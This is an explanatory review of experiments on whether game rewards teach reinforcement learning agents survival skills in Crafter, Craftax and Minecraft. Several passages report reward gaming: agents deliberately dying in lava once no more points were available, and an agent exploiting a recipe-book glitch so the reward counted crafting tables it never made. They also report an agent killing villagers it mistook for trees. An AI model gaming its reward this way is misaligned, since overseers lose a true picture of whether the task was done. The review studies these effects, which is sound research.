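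Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It did not enter lava in this way, and it was better at collecting diamonds and eating ripe plants. They trained only one agent with the penalty, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Park and colleagues independently found the same effect. Their agents also ended episodes early once they could unlock no further achievements, and a death penalty of 10 made them live longer and score higher. Diamonds take time to find and crops take time to ripen, so an agent that stays alive even when it gains nothing immediately has more chances at both.

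The agent that walked into lava understood food and water in the sense that its critic valued them correctly. Naderi and colleagues took states from the recorded games, changed the agent's health and thirst, and added or removed the visible water. In 82 per cent of cases, the presence of water raised the predicted return most when the agent was both thirsty and low on health. For cows and hunger, the figure was 83 per cent. The agent used what it had learned about survival for as long as staying alive increased its return.

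### Shelters on water

CrafterDojo is a set of recorded games and pretrained models for Crafter. No large collection of human play of the game exists, so Park and colleagues trained two kinds of expert agent to play it. They trained each for 10 billion steps, using PPO with a network that has memory. Both kinds received the standard reward and the penalty of 10 for dying, and one also earned 0.1 for every item it gained.

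Park and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every item the agent placed, to stop it from exploiting the reward by repeatedly placing and mining the same block. They did not penalize crafting because they wanted the agent to turn materials into tools.

The experts developed several behaviours that match no achievement. When an expert's energy was low, it built a shelter on water, where it could sleep out of reach of zombies, which do more damage to sleeping players. It sidestepped arrows or placed a stone in their path. It crossed lakes by placing stones and then removing them, which leaves walkable ground. The recorded games last 7,887 steps on average, and 69 per cent reach the time limit.

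About half of the actions in these games do nothing. Park and colleagues removed most of them before training other networks to imitate the experts. They kept waits of 20 steps or more while the agent was awake, so that the data would still include agents standing still to hide from monsters.

These results are more thoroughly documented than Hafner's, but they come from a different reward. The penalty for dying is almost half the total reward for all 22 achievements, so the designers made survival a goal. The agent got no reward for building shelters, so this counts as an instrumental skill, but it may have built them to avoid the penalty rather than to collect more achievements. Park and colleagues illustrate the behaviours with individual episodes. They could also count how often each occurs, because their program for captioning the games has rules for recognising shelters and blocked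 arrows.

The expert agents have little room left to improve in Crafter. Their Crafter score, a geometric mean of the success rates for the 22 achievements, is 97.3 per cent, against 50.5 per cent for human experts. These agents read the game state directly, but a network that learned to imitate them from images reached 97.7 per cent. The game remains harder under the original limit of a million steps. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent that reached 69.7 per cent of the maximum return under that limit, slightly above the human average of 65 per cent.

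### Craftax and the agents that stayed upstairs

Because Craftax-Classic had become easy, Matthews and colleagues added eight floors of dungeons, caves and other hostile terrain. The new game, Craftax, has 19 kinds of creature, 43 actions and 65 achievements. In early experiments, they gave agents 1 point for each achievement, as in Crafter. The agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons, and they learned to stay out.

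This survival skill also emerged from rewards for progress, but it wasn't the one the designers wanted, because most of the remaining achievements were underground. Matthews and colleagues responded by sorting the achievements into four groups worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points.

An example with invented figures shows why larger rewards help. An agent expects to collect 2 more points by staying on the surface. If it goes down instead, it has an even chance of unlocking one dungeon achievement before it dies. It should stay on the surface if that achievement is worth 1 or 3 points, and go down if it is worth 5 or 8. Raising the rewards for difficult steps makes the agent less careful, even though the reward has no term for danger.

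With the new amounts, agents did enter the first dungeon. PPO with memory went there most often, and after a billion steps it was the best of the algorithms that Matthews and colleagues tried. It had learned to defeat zombies for an easy reward, but its success fell as it went underground for better rewards, because zombies live only on the surface. It ignored the achievement for eating a ripe plant. It hardly ever reached the second floor below the surface, and continuing to 10 billion steps barely helped.

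Trained agents have not advanced much since. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best one averaged 18 per cent of the maximum reward. Two approaches that don't train a policy on the game's reward have gone further. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra play Craftax with an organised memory and written guidance for each floor. It obtained 51.4 per cent of the maximum in its only episode. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 15.8 per cent over five episodes with the same support.

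In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), coding agents wrote and repeatedly improved an ordinary computer program that plays Craftax. The final version reached the last floor in 50.5 per cent of 2,048 new worlds and beat the final boss in 28 per cent. Because the coding agents could read the game's source code and restart play from saved states, this result is weak evidence about whether reward alone teaches survival.

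Gallego's work is still relevant to how designers measure progress. When the coding agents saw only whole-episode results, the program reached the last floor in 0.29 per cent of worlds. Feedback on each floor helped, but changes that made the program more likely to reach the next floor tended to make it less likely to reach the last. In Gallego's example, a routine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but leaves the player with a 20 per cent chance of finishing is worth 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2), while one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and leaves the player well supplied, with a 50 per cent chance, is worth 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5). The greatest gains came after the coding agents began to judge each change by how often the player went on to reach the last floor. A reward for reaching the next milestone alone does not account for the food and health the player has left.

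### A point for every turn survived

*Training an RL Agent for 2D Minecraft* by Mikhail Vlasenko describes an agent for a turn-based survival game that he wrote. The game is between Crafter and the full version of Minecraft in complexity, with about 30 actions and monsters that attack in groups or blow up walls. The agent earns 1 point per turn survived, 20 for killing a zombie and 50 for mining a diamond, plus a bonus whenever it makes, obtains or mines something for the first time.

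In a recorded episode, the agent escapes from surrounding monsters by drinking speed potions it had saved, eating to restore its health, and fighting with a bow and at close range. Saving a potion brings no reward. The agent has almost no memory because it can see only its last four actions, but it doesn't need memory to keep track of the potions, which are visible in its inventory. Average scores levelled off at around 30,000 points, which is better than Vlasenko himself does.

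The agent receives a point for every turn it survives, so it is directly rewarded for staying alive by eating and escaping. Vlasenko did not train a version without this reward. The report is therefore good evidence that PPO can find survival skills in a moderately complex game with about 30 actions, but weak evidence that rewards for items alone would produce them.

### Item rewards in Minecraft

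A small research team ran the missing test in Minecraft itself. They started with a policy that Baker and colleagues had pretrained on human play and then trained to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent earned 1 point for each common item such as wood, dirt, sand or cobblestone, 5 for each piece of coal, iron ore or planks, and 25 for rarer materials. It earned nothing for eating, building a shelter or avoiding damage. It played in ordinary survival worlds with hunger, nights and monsters.

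Unlike a milestone reward, this reward never runs out, so the agent can always gain more by living longer. Even so, it did not learn to eat or build shelters. It gathered common and rare materials effectively but kept dying from hunger or at night.

The team concluded that agents may be effectively unable to learn some complex behaviour in Minecraft through standard reinforcement learning unless designers supply demonstrations or break the reward into carefully chosen parts. They argued that the link between hoarding items and staying alive was too indirect for the agent to discover. They also blamed the starting policy, which had already specialised in gathering and was unlikely to try anything else.

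The second explanation is plausible, and it weakens the general conclusion. Baker and colleagues' policy had learned some survival habits by imitating people, and later training for the diamond pickaxe may have reduced them. If so, the experiment shows only that lost behaviour is hard to recover in a specialised policy, not that item rewards can't teach survival.

The evidence is also limited because the team reported no death rates or survival times and did not compare the agent with the same policy before the new training. The agent may have lived no longer than before, or somewhat longer without showing any obvious new skill. Its success at gathering is also hard to interpret without that comparison, because the starting policy already gathered well.

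### Survival rewards and an iron-sword curriculum

The same team ran two further experiments. In one, it rewarded survival and exploration directly:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Entering a new patch of ground, 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Discovering a new biome (a type of landscape) | 100 |
| Each unit of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

In this scheme, the incentive to stay alive comes mostly from the penalty for dying. Surviving for half an hour, or 36,000 steps, earns only 7.2 points, while dying cancels the reward for 150 new patches of ground.

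The team had also noticed that ordinary training gave agents the least practice at night, when they died more often, because the next episode after a death started in daylight. To correct this bias, the team started 70 per cent of the episodes at night. The same bias could affect any agent that earns points for items and begins each new life in the morning.

The team reports that this agent explored new areas, kept away from monsters at night, avoided drowning and dangerous falls, and behaved differently by day and by night. The team calls the improvement over the starting policy significant but gives no figures. Damage and death carried penalties, so these are rewarded skills. The team does not mention eating or building a shelter. If the report is accurate, similar starting policies could learn to avoid danger when the reward covered it, so the failure with item rewards was not due to a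 complete inability to change.

In the other experiment, the team tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword through a curriculum of five phases. Each phase rewarded the materials for one stage, and the next phase continued from the resulting policy. The agent lost 50 points when it died and 0.1 at every tick (a twentieth of a second) to encourage it to work quickly. It made no meaningful progress. Depending on the settings, it either kept behaving as before or declined into random wandering.

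The two penalties may have worked against each other. At 0.1 per tick, the time penalty equals the penalty for dying after 500 ticks, or 25 seconds. Without discounting, an agent that expects to earn nothing for longer than that would do better to die at once. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the time penalties can total at most $0.1/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.997 this limit is 33 points, so dying remains worse. At 0.999 it is 100 points, and an agent that expects to earn nothing for more than about 700 ticks would do better to die. These figures are calculated from the reward, and the team did not report any agent seeking death.

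The agent more likely failed because it almost never reached a rewarded step. Each training phase lasted 10,000 ticks, with ten copies of the game running at once. Even if every copy ran for the full 10,000, the five phases total half a million ticks, or about seven hours of play. DreamerV2 had 100 times as many steps in Crafter, where each step achieves far more. The team found the lack of progress unsurprising, given the limited scope of its experiments and the difficulty of making an iron sword.

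The paper also proposed that the policy had acquired its own goals in pretraining and pursued those instead of the new rewards. The results don't require this explanation, because the training method penalised the policy for moving away from its earlier version, and that penalty alone would preserve old habits. When rewards are very rare, weakening the penalty would let the policy drift without giving it anything better to learn, and its behaviour would look like random wandering.

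The iron-sword curriculum also casts doubt on the claim about unlearnable skills. The team recommended breaking rewards into parts to get around the problem, but the curriculum did this and still failed. Short training would explain this failure and might also explain the missing survival skills.

### Where the experiments differ

The successes and the failure differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. Crafter rewards the first drink and the first meal, its dangers arrive within a few hundred steps, one action places a whole block, and its agents trained from a random start for tens of millions to billions of steps. The item experiment in Minecraft had none of these advantages, except possibly long training, as the team did not report how long its agents trained. A useful next experiment would remove only Crafter's health term and its achievements for eating, drinking and waking,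 then count how often agents still eat, drink and seal themselves in.

| Experiment | Reward | Danger | Action size | Training steps | Starting policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, Hafner | 1 per achievement, ±0.1 per health point | Hunger, thirst, fatigue, monsters, lava | 17 actions; one places a block | 50 million | Random | Sealed caves, bridges and plantations, observed but not counted |
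| Craftax-Classic, Naderi and colleagues | As in Crafter | As in Crafter | As in Crafter | 10 billion | Random | Eats and drinks, but 69% of episodes end in lava |
| Craftax-Classic, Park and colleagues | As in Crafter, −10 for death; one expert also ±0.1 per item | As in Crafter | As in Crafter | 10 billion per expert | Random | Shelters on water; 69% of episodes reach the time limit |
| Craftax, Matthews and colleagues | First 1 per achievement, later 1, 3, 5 or 8; ±0.1 per health point | As in Crafter, plus stronger monsters on lower floors | 43 actions; one places a block | 1 billion with the later reward | Random | Avoids dungeons under the first reward, enters the top one under the later reward |
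| 2D Minecraft, Vlasenko | 1 per turn, 20 per zombie, 50 per diamond, discovery bonus | Groups of monsters | About 30 actions; one places a block | About 1,000 GPU-hours over all runs | Random | Eats, saves potions, escapes when surrounded |
| Minecraft, items | 1, 5 or 25 per item | Hunger, night, monsters | Mouse and keyboard; many actions per block | Not stated | Pretrained, then specialised in diamond pickaxes | Gathers items, learns neither eating nor shelter |
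| Minecraft, survival | Exploration and time alive, less damage and death | As above, with 70% of starts at night | As above | Not stated | As above | Reported to avoid monsters, drowning and falls |
| Minecraft, iron sword | Materials in five phases, −50 for death, −0.1 per tick | Hunger, night, monsters | As above | 10,000 ticks per phase, ten games at once | Pretrained | No meaningful progress |

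## Milestone rewards on the way to a Minecraft diamond

The policy that gathered items but learned neither to eat nor to build a shelter came from a much larger experiment, in which Baker and colleagues trained it with rewards for milestones from the first log to a diamond pickaxe. They released the agent, and other researchers have since studied what else the training did to it. Its success came partly from the milestones and partly from the human play it had imitated. Agents trained without human play give some idea of how much each contributed.

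### Between two rewards

After earning its points for an iron pickaxe, an agent gets little or no further reward until it finds a diamond. Almost all diamond ore lies in a narrow band of layers near the bottom of the world, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *GROOT*. The agent has to dig down to that band and then tunnel sideways until it finds ore, while avoiding lava, surviving monsters and keeping its pickaxe. Baker and colleagues report that human players often need more than 10,000 actions for this step.

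An agent that collects diamonds must have learned to dig down, because diamonds are underground. Eating, lighting the tunnel and walling off a cave only improve the odds, and an agent that does none of them can still find a diamond in a lucky episode. So although milestone counts are good evidence that an agent can dig, they don't reliably show whether it can look after itself.

Even digging for diamonds is hard. Cai and colleagues built an agent that imitates what it sees in a short video clip. They gave it a diamond pickaxe and the ability to see in the dark, then showed it a clip of digging down and, once it had reached the right depth, a clip of tunnelling sideways. The agent found diamonds in 4 of 25 ten-minute attempts. STEVE-1, another instruction-following agent, found none under the same conditions because it could not stay at the right depth and got stuck in the unbreakable rock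 at the bottom. Both agents were given the tool and the plan, which an agent trained on milestones has to work out for itself.

Discounting makes the gap wider. Baker and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.999, higher than Hafner and colleagues did for DreamerV3, but even then a reward 10,000 steps away is worth less than 1/20,000 of its original value. An agent that has just made an iron pickaxe therefore has almost no incentive to look for diamonds that far off. Training has to work backwards from lucky finds. An agent that happens to be tunnelling at the right depth finds a diamond within a minute or so, which makes it more likely to tunnel there again. Digging down to that depth is reinforced only after that. A habit that only keeps the agent alive during the search is probably reinforced last, if at all.

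### Starting from scratch

The MineRL competitions made the diamond task a public contest and used the rising item rewards described earlier. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), which still uses the task, describes the rules. An episode ends when the agent dies, obtains a diamond or reaches 18,000 frames (15 minutes). The agent's score is its average total milestone reward over 500 episodes in worlds it has not seen. The first contest, in 2019, allowed each agent 8 million steps of play. No entry obtained a diamond, and the winner averaged about 62 points, compared with the 256 points awarded for an iron pickaxe alone.

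*Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that entrants had to train their agents from scratch but could use human recordings, and that every top method imitated human play to some degree. According to Baker and colleagues, agents in earlier work always used simplified controls and, at best, obtained a diamond in about one in a thousand 15-minute episodes. Much of that work, including one study with a curriculum of 107 items, gave agents ready-made actions for crafting and attacking.

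Yuan and colleagues studied why learning is difficult using much shorter tasks. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on five basic skills, with suitable extra rewards for each, and then repeated the training with the target closer to the agent's starting point. Success rates rose from 40, 26, 4, 4 and 0 per cent to 99, 81, 16, 14 and 44 per cent, respectively. The skills were the same in both cases, so much of the difficulty had been in finding the target. An agent that starts with no tree nearby may wander at random without ever reaching one, and then training has no success to reinforce.

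Distance is only part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues' finding that PPO, when rewarded only for success, could not learn to milk a cow or shear a sheep even with the animal within ten blocks. Success rates on two of the five skills also stayed below 20 per cent with the target close by, while other agents had reached 25 and 27 per cent by imitating people.

Plan4MC trains one policy only to search, rewarding it for covering new ground. Other policies handle a target once it is in view, and crafting takes a single action. The language model behind ChatGPT listed what each item requires, and a search program turns that list into a plan. The system needed 7 million training steps and could make iron pickaxes. Without the searching policy, its average success rate fell from 42 to 19 per cent on tasks that start with cutting trees, and from 29 to 10 per cent on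 tasks that involve mining stone. On tasks that involve mining ore, it fell only from 27 to 24 per cent, perhaps because the searching policy explores only the surface.

Plan4MC's designers and the language model worked out in advance almost everything the agent must do between milestones. This makes it an efficient way to get iron, but it doesn't test whether a reward for iron teaches an agent anything else.

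DreamerV3 is a better test. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent one point for each of twelve items. Three are pickaxes (of wood, stone and iron), two are the crafting table and the furnace, and the other seven are materials, from logs and planks up to iron ingots and the diamond itself. The agent had to work out by itself how to get from one item to the next. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. In the first version of their paper, 24 of 40 runs found at least one diamond, and the most successful run found diamonds in only six of its 2,700 or more episodes. In the version that *Nature* published in 2025, every run found a diamond.

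DreamerV3 had no human recordings to learn from, so the milestone rewards, along with a tiny reward for health, must have produced the whole chain of skills. The controls helped, because blocks broke faster than in the normal game and crafting an item took a single action. Yuan and colleagues note that the method still needed more than 10 million steps to harvest cobblestone.

DreamerV3's half-hour episodes are long enough to include a night, so they are relevant to whether agents learn to take shelter. But Hafner and colleagues measured progress by the items the agent obtained, which is little evidence of how it got through the night. An agent working toward diamonds may well be underground by nightfall whether or not it has learned to hide.

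*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which was trained entirely on recordings of human play. The agent learned a model of the game, practised inside it, and then obtained diamonds in the real game using mouse and keyboard controls, though in fewer than one episode in a hundred. Any survival habits it showed could have come from the people in the recordings, so Dreamer 4 is less useful than DreamerV3 for finding out which behaviours reward alone produces.

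Newer papers still use milestones, but with different lists and sometimes for a different purpose. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) lists ten milestones on the way to a diamond and fourteen more on the way to the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. *EviCraft* (2026) scores six models on 22 survival milestones, with 150 points for a diamond and 170 for a diamond pickaxe, but uses the points only to evaluate the agents, not to train them. In *ARM-FM* (2025), foundation models write the intermediate rewards for a similar game in which the task itself rewards only the diamond.

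### Rewarding a policy that had watched people play

Baker and colleagues trained their agent to make a diamond pickaxe, a harder goal than a diamond, within ten minutes of starting a new world and with the same controls as a human player. To build the reward, they worked backwards from the pickaxe through the tech tree, estimated how many of each item a person would gather, and grouped the items into four tiers.

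| Tier | Items, with the number that earns reward | Reward for the full number of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestone, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamond | 3 diamonds, 1 diamond pickaxe | 8 |

A single plank therefore earns 1/20 of a point and a crafting table a whole point. Without this division, an agent could have neglected the crafting table in favour of planks, which it can collect in bulk. Everything up to and including the iron pickaxe adds up to 24 points. In the top tier, the quantities determine only the reward per item and don't cap the total, so the agent earns 8/3 points for every diamond and 8 for every diamond pickaxe. It can therefore gain more by staying alive until the ten minutes are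 over, even after it has reached every milestone.

The agent started from a policy that could already do some of this, and training could easily have destroyed what it knew. Reinforcement learning changes the whole network whenever it strengthens one behaviour. If the network spends its first weeks of play learning to chop wood for reward, it may forget how to use a furnace long before it has any iron to smelt. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy:

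$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pretrained}}, \pi)$$

In any situation, each policy gives a probability to every possible action. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and $\rho$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A high $\rho$ kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to protect its skills. $\rho$ started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at roughly 0.03.

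The penalty also changes how the agent explores. Designers usually add a bonus for randomness so that the agent tries everything when it can't predict where the next reward is. In Minecraft, that mostly produces aimless movement. With the drift penalty, an agent whose options seem equally valuable does what a human player would probably do next, which is far more likely to lead to something new.

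Training took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. The agent played about 1.4 million episodes, or 16.8 billion frames (the main text of the paper gives slightly lower figures). That is 168 times as much play as one DreamerV3 run and about 2,100 times the limit in the first MineRL competition.

### Three starting points

Baker and colleagues used the same reward to train from three starting policies. The first had random weights. The second was the foundation model, which had imitated all 70,000 hours of video. The third, the early-game model, was the foundation model trained further to imitate videos from the first minutes of a new world. They found these videos by searching for phrases such as "let's play episode 1". They also trained the early-game model without the drift penalty.

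| Starting policy | What it learned to obtain | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A few sticks from breaking leaves; never logs reliably | Almost none |
| Foundation model | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots | About 13 |
| Early-game model | Every item, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes | About 25 |
| Early-game model, no drift penalty | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only | Low; progress stopped after 100,000 episodes |

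The reward was identical in all four runs, so the milestones alone can't explain the success. An agent starting from random weights learned almost nothing from them, even though it could earn a point for wood. The extra imitation training before the third run was small compared with the original pretraining. Baker and colleagues saw no new behaviour in the resulting early-game model, but it collected 4.3 times as many logs and made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model. That increase was enough for reinforcement learning to get past the point where it had stalled.

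However, starting with a more skilled model did not guarantee a better final result. Another version, trained to imitate people building a basic house, could already make stone tools. In a preliminary comparison, it learned faster than the early-game model at first but fell behind after 800,000 episodes. Each of these results comes from a single training run. The run without the penalty also used a much lower learning rate, because the agent did not even learn to collect logs at the usual one.

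The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes and found a diamond in almost 20 per cent. Human players with the same goal did so in 57 and 15 per cent, but they made the diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent of episodes, nearly five times as often as the agent. *EviCraft* warns that rates like these reflect both the difficulty of a milestone and the time left after the previous one. Dividing each rate by the previous one helps a little. About a quarter of iron pickaxes led to a diamond, for both the agent and the human players. After finding a diamond, human players went on to make the diamond pickaxe in four out of five episodes, but the agent did so in only one out of eight. The diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table within reach, so an agent that finds one diamond may still have a lot to do.

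### The crafting table left behind

A milestone reward can also lead an agent away from the next milestone. Baker and colleagues describe this happening just after the agent has made a wooden pickaxe. The next reward is for cobblestone, and the fastest way to get it is to dig straight down. A stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones and two sticks, and the agent can only make it at a crafting table, which is now at the top of the hole.

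A better plan is to spend a few seconds breaking the table and picking it up before digging. If that takes 60 steps, discounting reduces all later rewards by about 6 per cent, a small loss compared with the benefit of having the table at hand when the cobblestone is ready. The best policy under this reward therefore takes the table along. But until the agent makes its first stone pickaxe, picking up the table only delays the cobblestone, so training discourages it. By the time the agent starts earning rewards for stone pickaxes, it has a strong habit of leaving the table behind.

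The agent's short memory probably makes this worse. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretability in Action* that the agent can look back over only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. After digging for longer than that, it has no record of where the table was, so it has to come across it again or make another. The listed items need only five logs, but the agent was rewarded for eight, partly so that it would have wood for a second table. It rarely collected the extra logs.

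The best agent somehow got past the problem, since it went on to make iron pickaxes in most episodes. Baker and colleagues mention, among its skills, returning to objects it had placed earlier, such as crafting tables. Human play may also have helped, because experienced Minecraft players know they will need the table again, and a policy that imitates them can pick up the habit of keeping it without having learned why it is useful.

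### Why the foundation model stalled

In their original paper, Baker and colleagues suggested that the foundation model stopped at iron ingots because it was too unlikely to smelt one by chance, even with ore and a furnace. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand stories about surprising behaviour in machine learning. Jeff Clune co-authored both papers.

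According to this account, the agent found a glitch in the game's recipe book, a menu that fills in the ingredients for an item. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients have moved into place, the item can appear in the inventory without having been made. The player can't use it and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent could collect the point for a crafting table this way, but it needed a real table to make a wooden pickaxe. The researchers thought this was the main reason why training from the foundation model failed to get that far.

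The early-game model did not get stuck exploiting the glitch, which Dharna and colleagues attribute to a stronger habit of gathering and crafting in the ordinary way. An agent that really crafts its table soon discovers the further rewards that a real table makes possible. It then has reason to drop the glitch, which gives a point immediately but forfeits those later rewards. An agent that finds the glitch first may never discover them.

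The two accounts don't fit together well. In the original paper, the run that started from the foundation model learned to mine iron ore. No recipe produces iron ore, and mining it requires a stone pickaxe, which requires a working crafting table, so an agent with only phantom crafting tables could not have mined it. The glitch may have held back some episodes or some stage of training, or the account of it may describe a different run. The glitch may also have discouraged smelting if it worked for ingots too, but that is a guess. The published item counts are firmer evidence, and they show that progress stalled at the furnace rather than at the first pickaxe.

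### What the training removed

The foundation model had learned many behaviors from human play besides crafting, including hunting and searching villages for chests. The drift penalty was meant to preserve skills, but it mainly protected those the agent would need to obtain the pickaxe. Cai and colleagues later compared three versions of the policy on a broad set of tasks, and the one trained for diamonds performed worst.

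The benchmark by Cai and colleagues has 30 tasks in six groups, including building, exploring and surviving. They recorded ten short videos of each agent attempting every task, and 15 students with some experience of Minecraft made 1,500 comparisons between pairs of videos. Human players ranked first, followed in order by GROOT, two versions of STEVE-1, the early-game model, the foundation model and the diamond-trained policy. Cai and colleagues write that the diamond-trained policy had lost most abilities not needed to get diamonds, and it began by looking for a tree wherever they put it.

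The ranking alone is weak support for this. None of the three policies could receive instructions, so they could do well only on tasks that matched what they already did. The videos last 30 seconds at the game's normal speed, so an agent that starts by looking for wood has little time to show anything else. The ratings of the foundation model and the diamond-trained policy are also close, and their 95 per cent ranges overlap. Cai and colleagues' observations of the agent's behaviour are more convincing than its ranking.

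Even then, "lost" may be too strong. A network that always heads for the nearest tree may have forgotten how to hunt, or it may still be able to hunt but almost never do so. In either case, the drift penalty couldn't do much to preserve hunting, assuming that training applied it only in situations the agent reached, because an agent that never goes near a cow wouldn't be penalized for departing from what people do with one.

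The distinction matters for the later experiment with item rewards, in which the same policy failed to eat. If the policy had lost the skill, it would have had to relearn it from scratch under the new reward, whereas a dormant skill would have needed to appear a few times for training to strengthen it.

### A villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues studied how the diamond-trained agent decides what to do. They found about the same success rates as the original paper: 80 per cent for the iron pickaxe, 20 per cent for diamonds and 2 per cent for the diamond pickaxe. When the agent succeeds, it takes three to ten minutes to do a task that takes proficient players more than twenty. It goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and works through the steps in almost the same way every time.

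The agent keeps this up for minutes, although its memory covers only a few seconds. Jucys and colleagues found that it attends mostly to the last three or four frames and a few earlier key frames, such as the moment it made a stone pickaxe. They cautiously suggest that the agent uses the key frames to identify which part of the task it has reached.

The agent sometimes followed its routine when it was not useful. In one trial, it started with enough logs for a crafting table, but it opened the inventory, picked up the logs, threw them away and went to find a tree. The researchers had to run over 500 more episodes to see this rare lapse again. In another trial, they gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which gives about 20 times the reward of a log. It chose the tree the first time and the ore the second. The researchers present these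 trials as anecdotes, and two episodes are too few to show a preference.

They had more success with a villager, one of the game's peaceful characters. They placed one in brown clothes under leaves and logs and fenced it in with invisible blocks so it couldn't walk away. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, the agent punched it to death, which takes about 20 blows. With two such villagers at equal distances to the left and right, the agent went for each about half the time. It also sometimes attacked villagers standing under trees in an ordinary village, but stopped when they ran off.

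Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, an established term for an agent competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation. But it looks more like the agent mistook what it saw. It had learned to hit a brown upright thing beneath leaves until it broke, and in training that thing was a tree. As far as anyone can tell, its goal was still wood. It also isn't clear that the reward caused the behaviour, because the researchers report no test of the foundation model in the same scene. The foundation model had already learned from people to chop trees, and reward training may only have made the habit harder to interrupt.

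### Skills that reward created and skills it selected

When an agent first learns from human play, reward may lead it to a new behavior or make it repeat one it already learned from people. Comparing the policy before and after reward training helps tell the two apart, as do the runs in which Baker and colleagues changed the training conditions.

The early-game model could obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables before it received any reward, so reward made it use those existing skills more often. It never made an iron pickaxe at that stage, so the iron pickaxe was new if we count only finished items. But the videos had included players smelting iron, and Baker and colleagues thought the policy might already have been able to smelt but couldn't show it until it had the ore. The run without the drift penalty supports this idea. It lost access to everything beyond the first four items,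 as we would expect if the later skills were remembered from the videos rather than newly discovered. The lower learning rate in that run is another possible cause.

Reward did more than select among behaviors the agent already knew. The agent made iron pickaxes more reliably than human players did, and when it made a diamond pickaxe, it was much faster than the typical human player. The average player in a video doesn't play like that, so reward at least arranged familiar behaviors into a more efficient sequence. DreamerV3 shows that reward can also teach the sequence as far as a diamond without any human play, if the controls are easier.

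Baker and colleagues also saw the agent explore caves, mine in efficient patterns and burn wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron tools. The agent received no reward for any of this. Burning an old pickaxe is an instrumental skill, because the agent had already received the reward for making it and could save its other materials. Human players do this too, though, and the paper doesn't report how often the policy did it before reward training. The agent could have discovered the trick itself, or learned it from a video and kept it because it was useful.

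Torches are a clearer but less encouraging case. The designers rewarded the agent for obtaining up to 16 of them because torches light the way and stop monsters from appearing nearby. They did not reward placing torches, and the agent rarely placed any. Human players routinely light their tunnels, so the training videos must have contained many examples, yet the reward for diamonds did not make the habit common. The agent had only ten minutes, so placing a torch may have taken more time than it saved.

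The short episodes probably affected sheltering even more. A new Minecraft world starts in the morning and stays light for more than ten minutes, so the agent encountered caves in training but hardly any nights on the surface. Hunger sets in slowly, so it also had little reason to eat. Over 230,000 hours of play, the rewards did almost nothing to preserve whatever it had learned from people about surviving the night.

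## Curricula and exploration bonuses

Baker and colleagues rewarded the same list of items throughout training. A designer can instead change the tasks or the rewards as the agent improves. This choice affects which skills the agent can learn, because an agent that never holds an iron ingot can't discover a use for one.

### A maze that required easier mazes

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver et al., 2017) tested this with a maze in Minecraft. The agent had to find a target among four rooms separated by walls with doorways and lava with bridges. The maze also had four easier versions: a single room, two rooms with lava between them, two rooms with a wall between them, and three rooms with both obstacles.

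An agent trained only on the full maze made no progress, and one trained on an even mix of all five versions learned slowly. A hand-made schedule that moved the agent from the single room to the full maze over 2 million steps produced an acceptable result.

Matiisen and colleagues then replaced the schedule with a program they call the teacher. It keeps the agent's recent scores on each version, fits a line through them, and gives most of the practice to the version with the steepest line. A falling line counts as much as a rising one because it means the agent is forgetting. The teacher did about as well as the hand-made schedule without anyone setting the length of each stage.

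A curriculum doesn't always help much. In another experiment, a network learned to add two numbers whose lengths varied separately, and practising all lengths equally worked about as well as the curricula. Order matters most when each task is nearly impossible to learn without the one before. A sensible order also isn't enough by itself. The five-phase iron-sword curriculum had one, but each phase ended after 10,000 ticks regardless of what the agent had learned.

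### Simon Says with 107 items

Minecraft's tech tree is a natural place to test a curriculum because many items depend on others. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items on request, from dirt to diamond armour. In this task, called "Simon Says", the agent sees a code for one item and receives 1 point if it obtains that item within five minutes. It then gets another request in the same world. An episode lasts up to half an hour but ends early if the agent dies or fails two requests in a row. The next episode starts in a new world, and the agent has an even chance of keeping its inventory.

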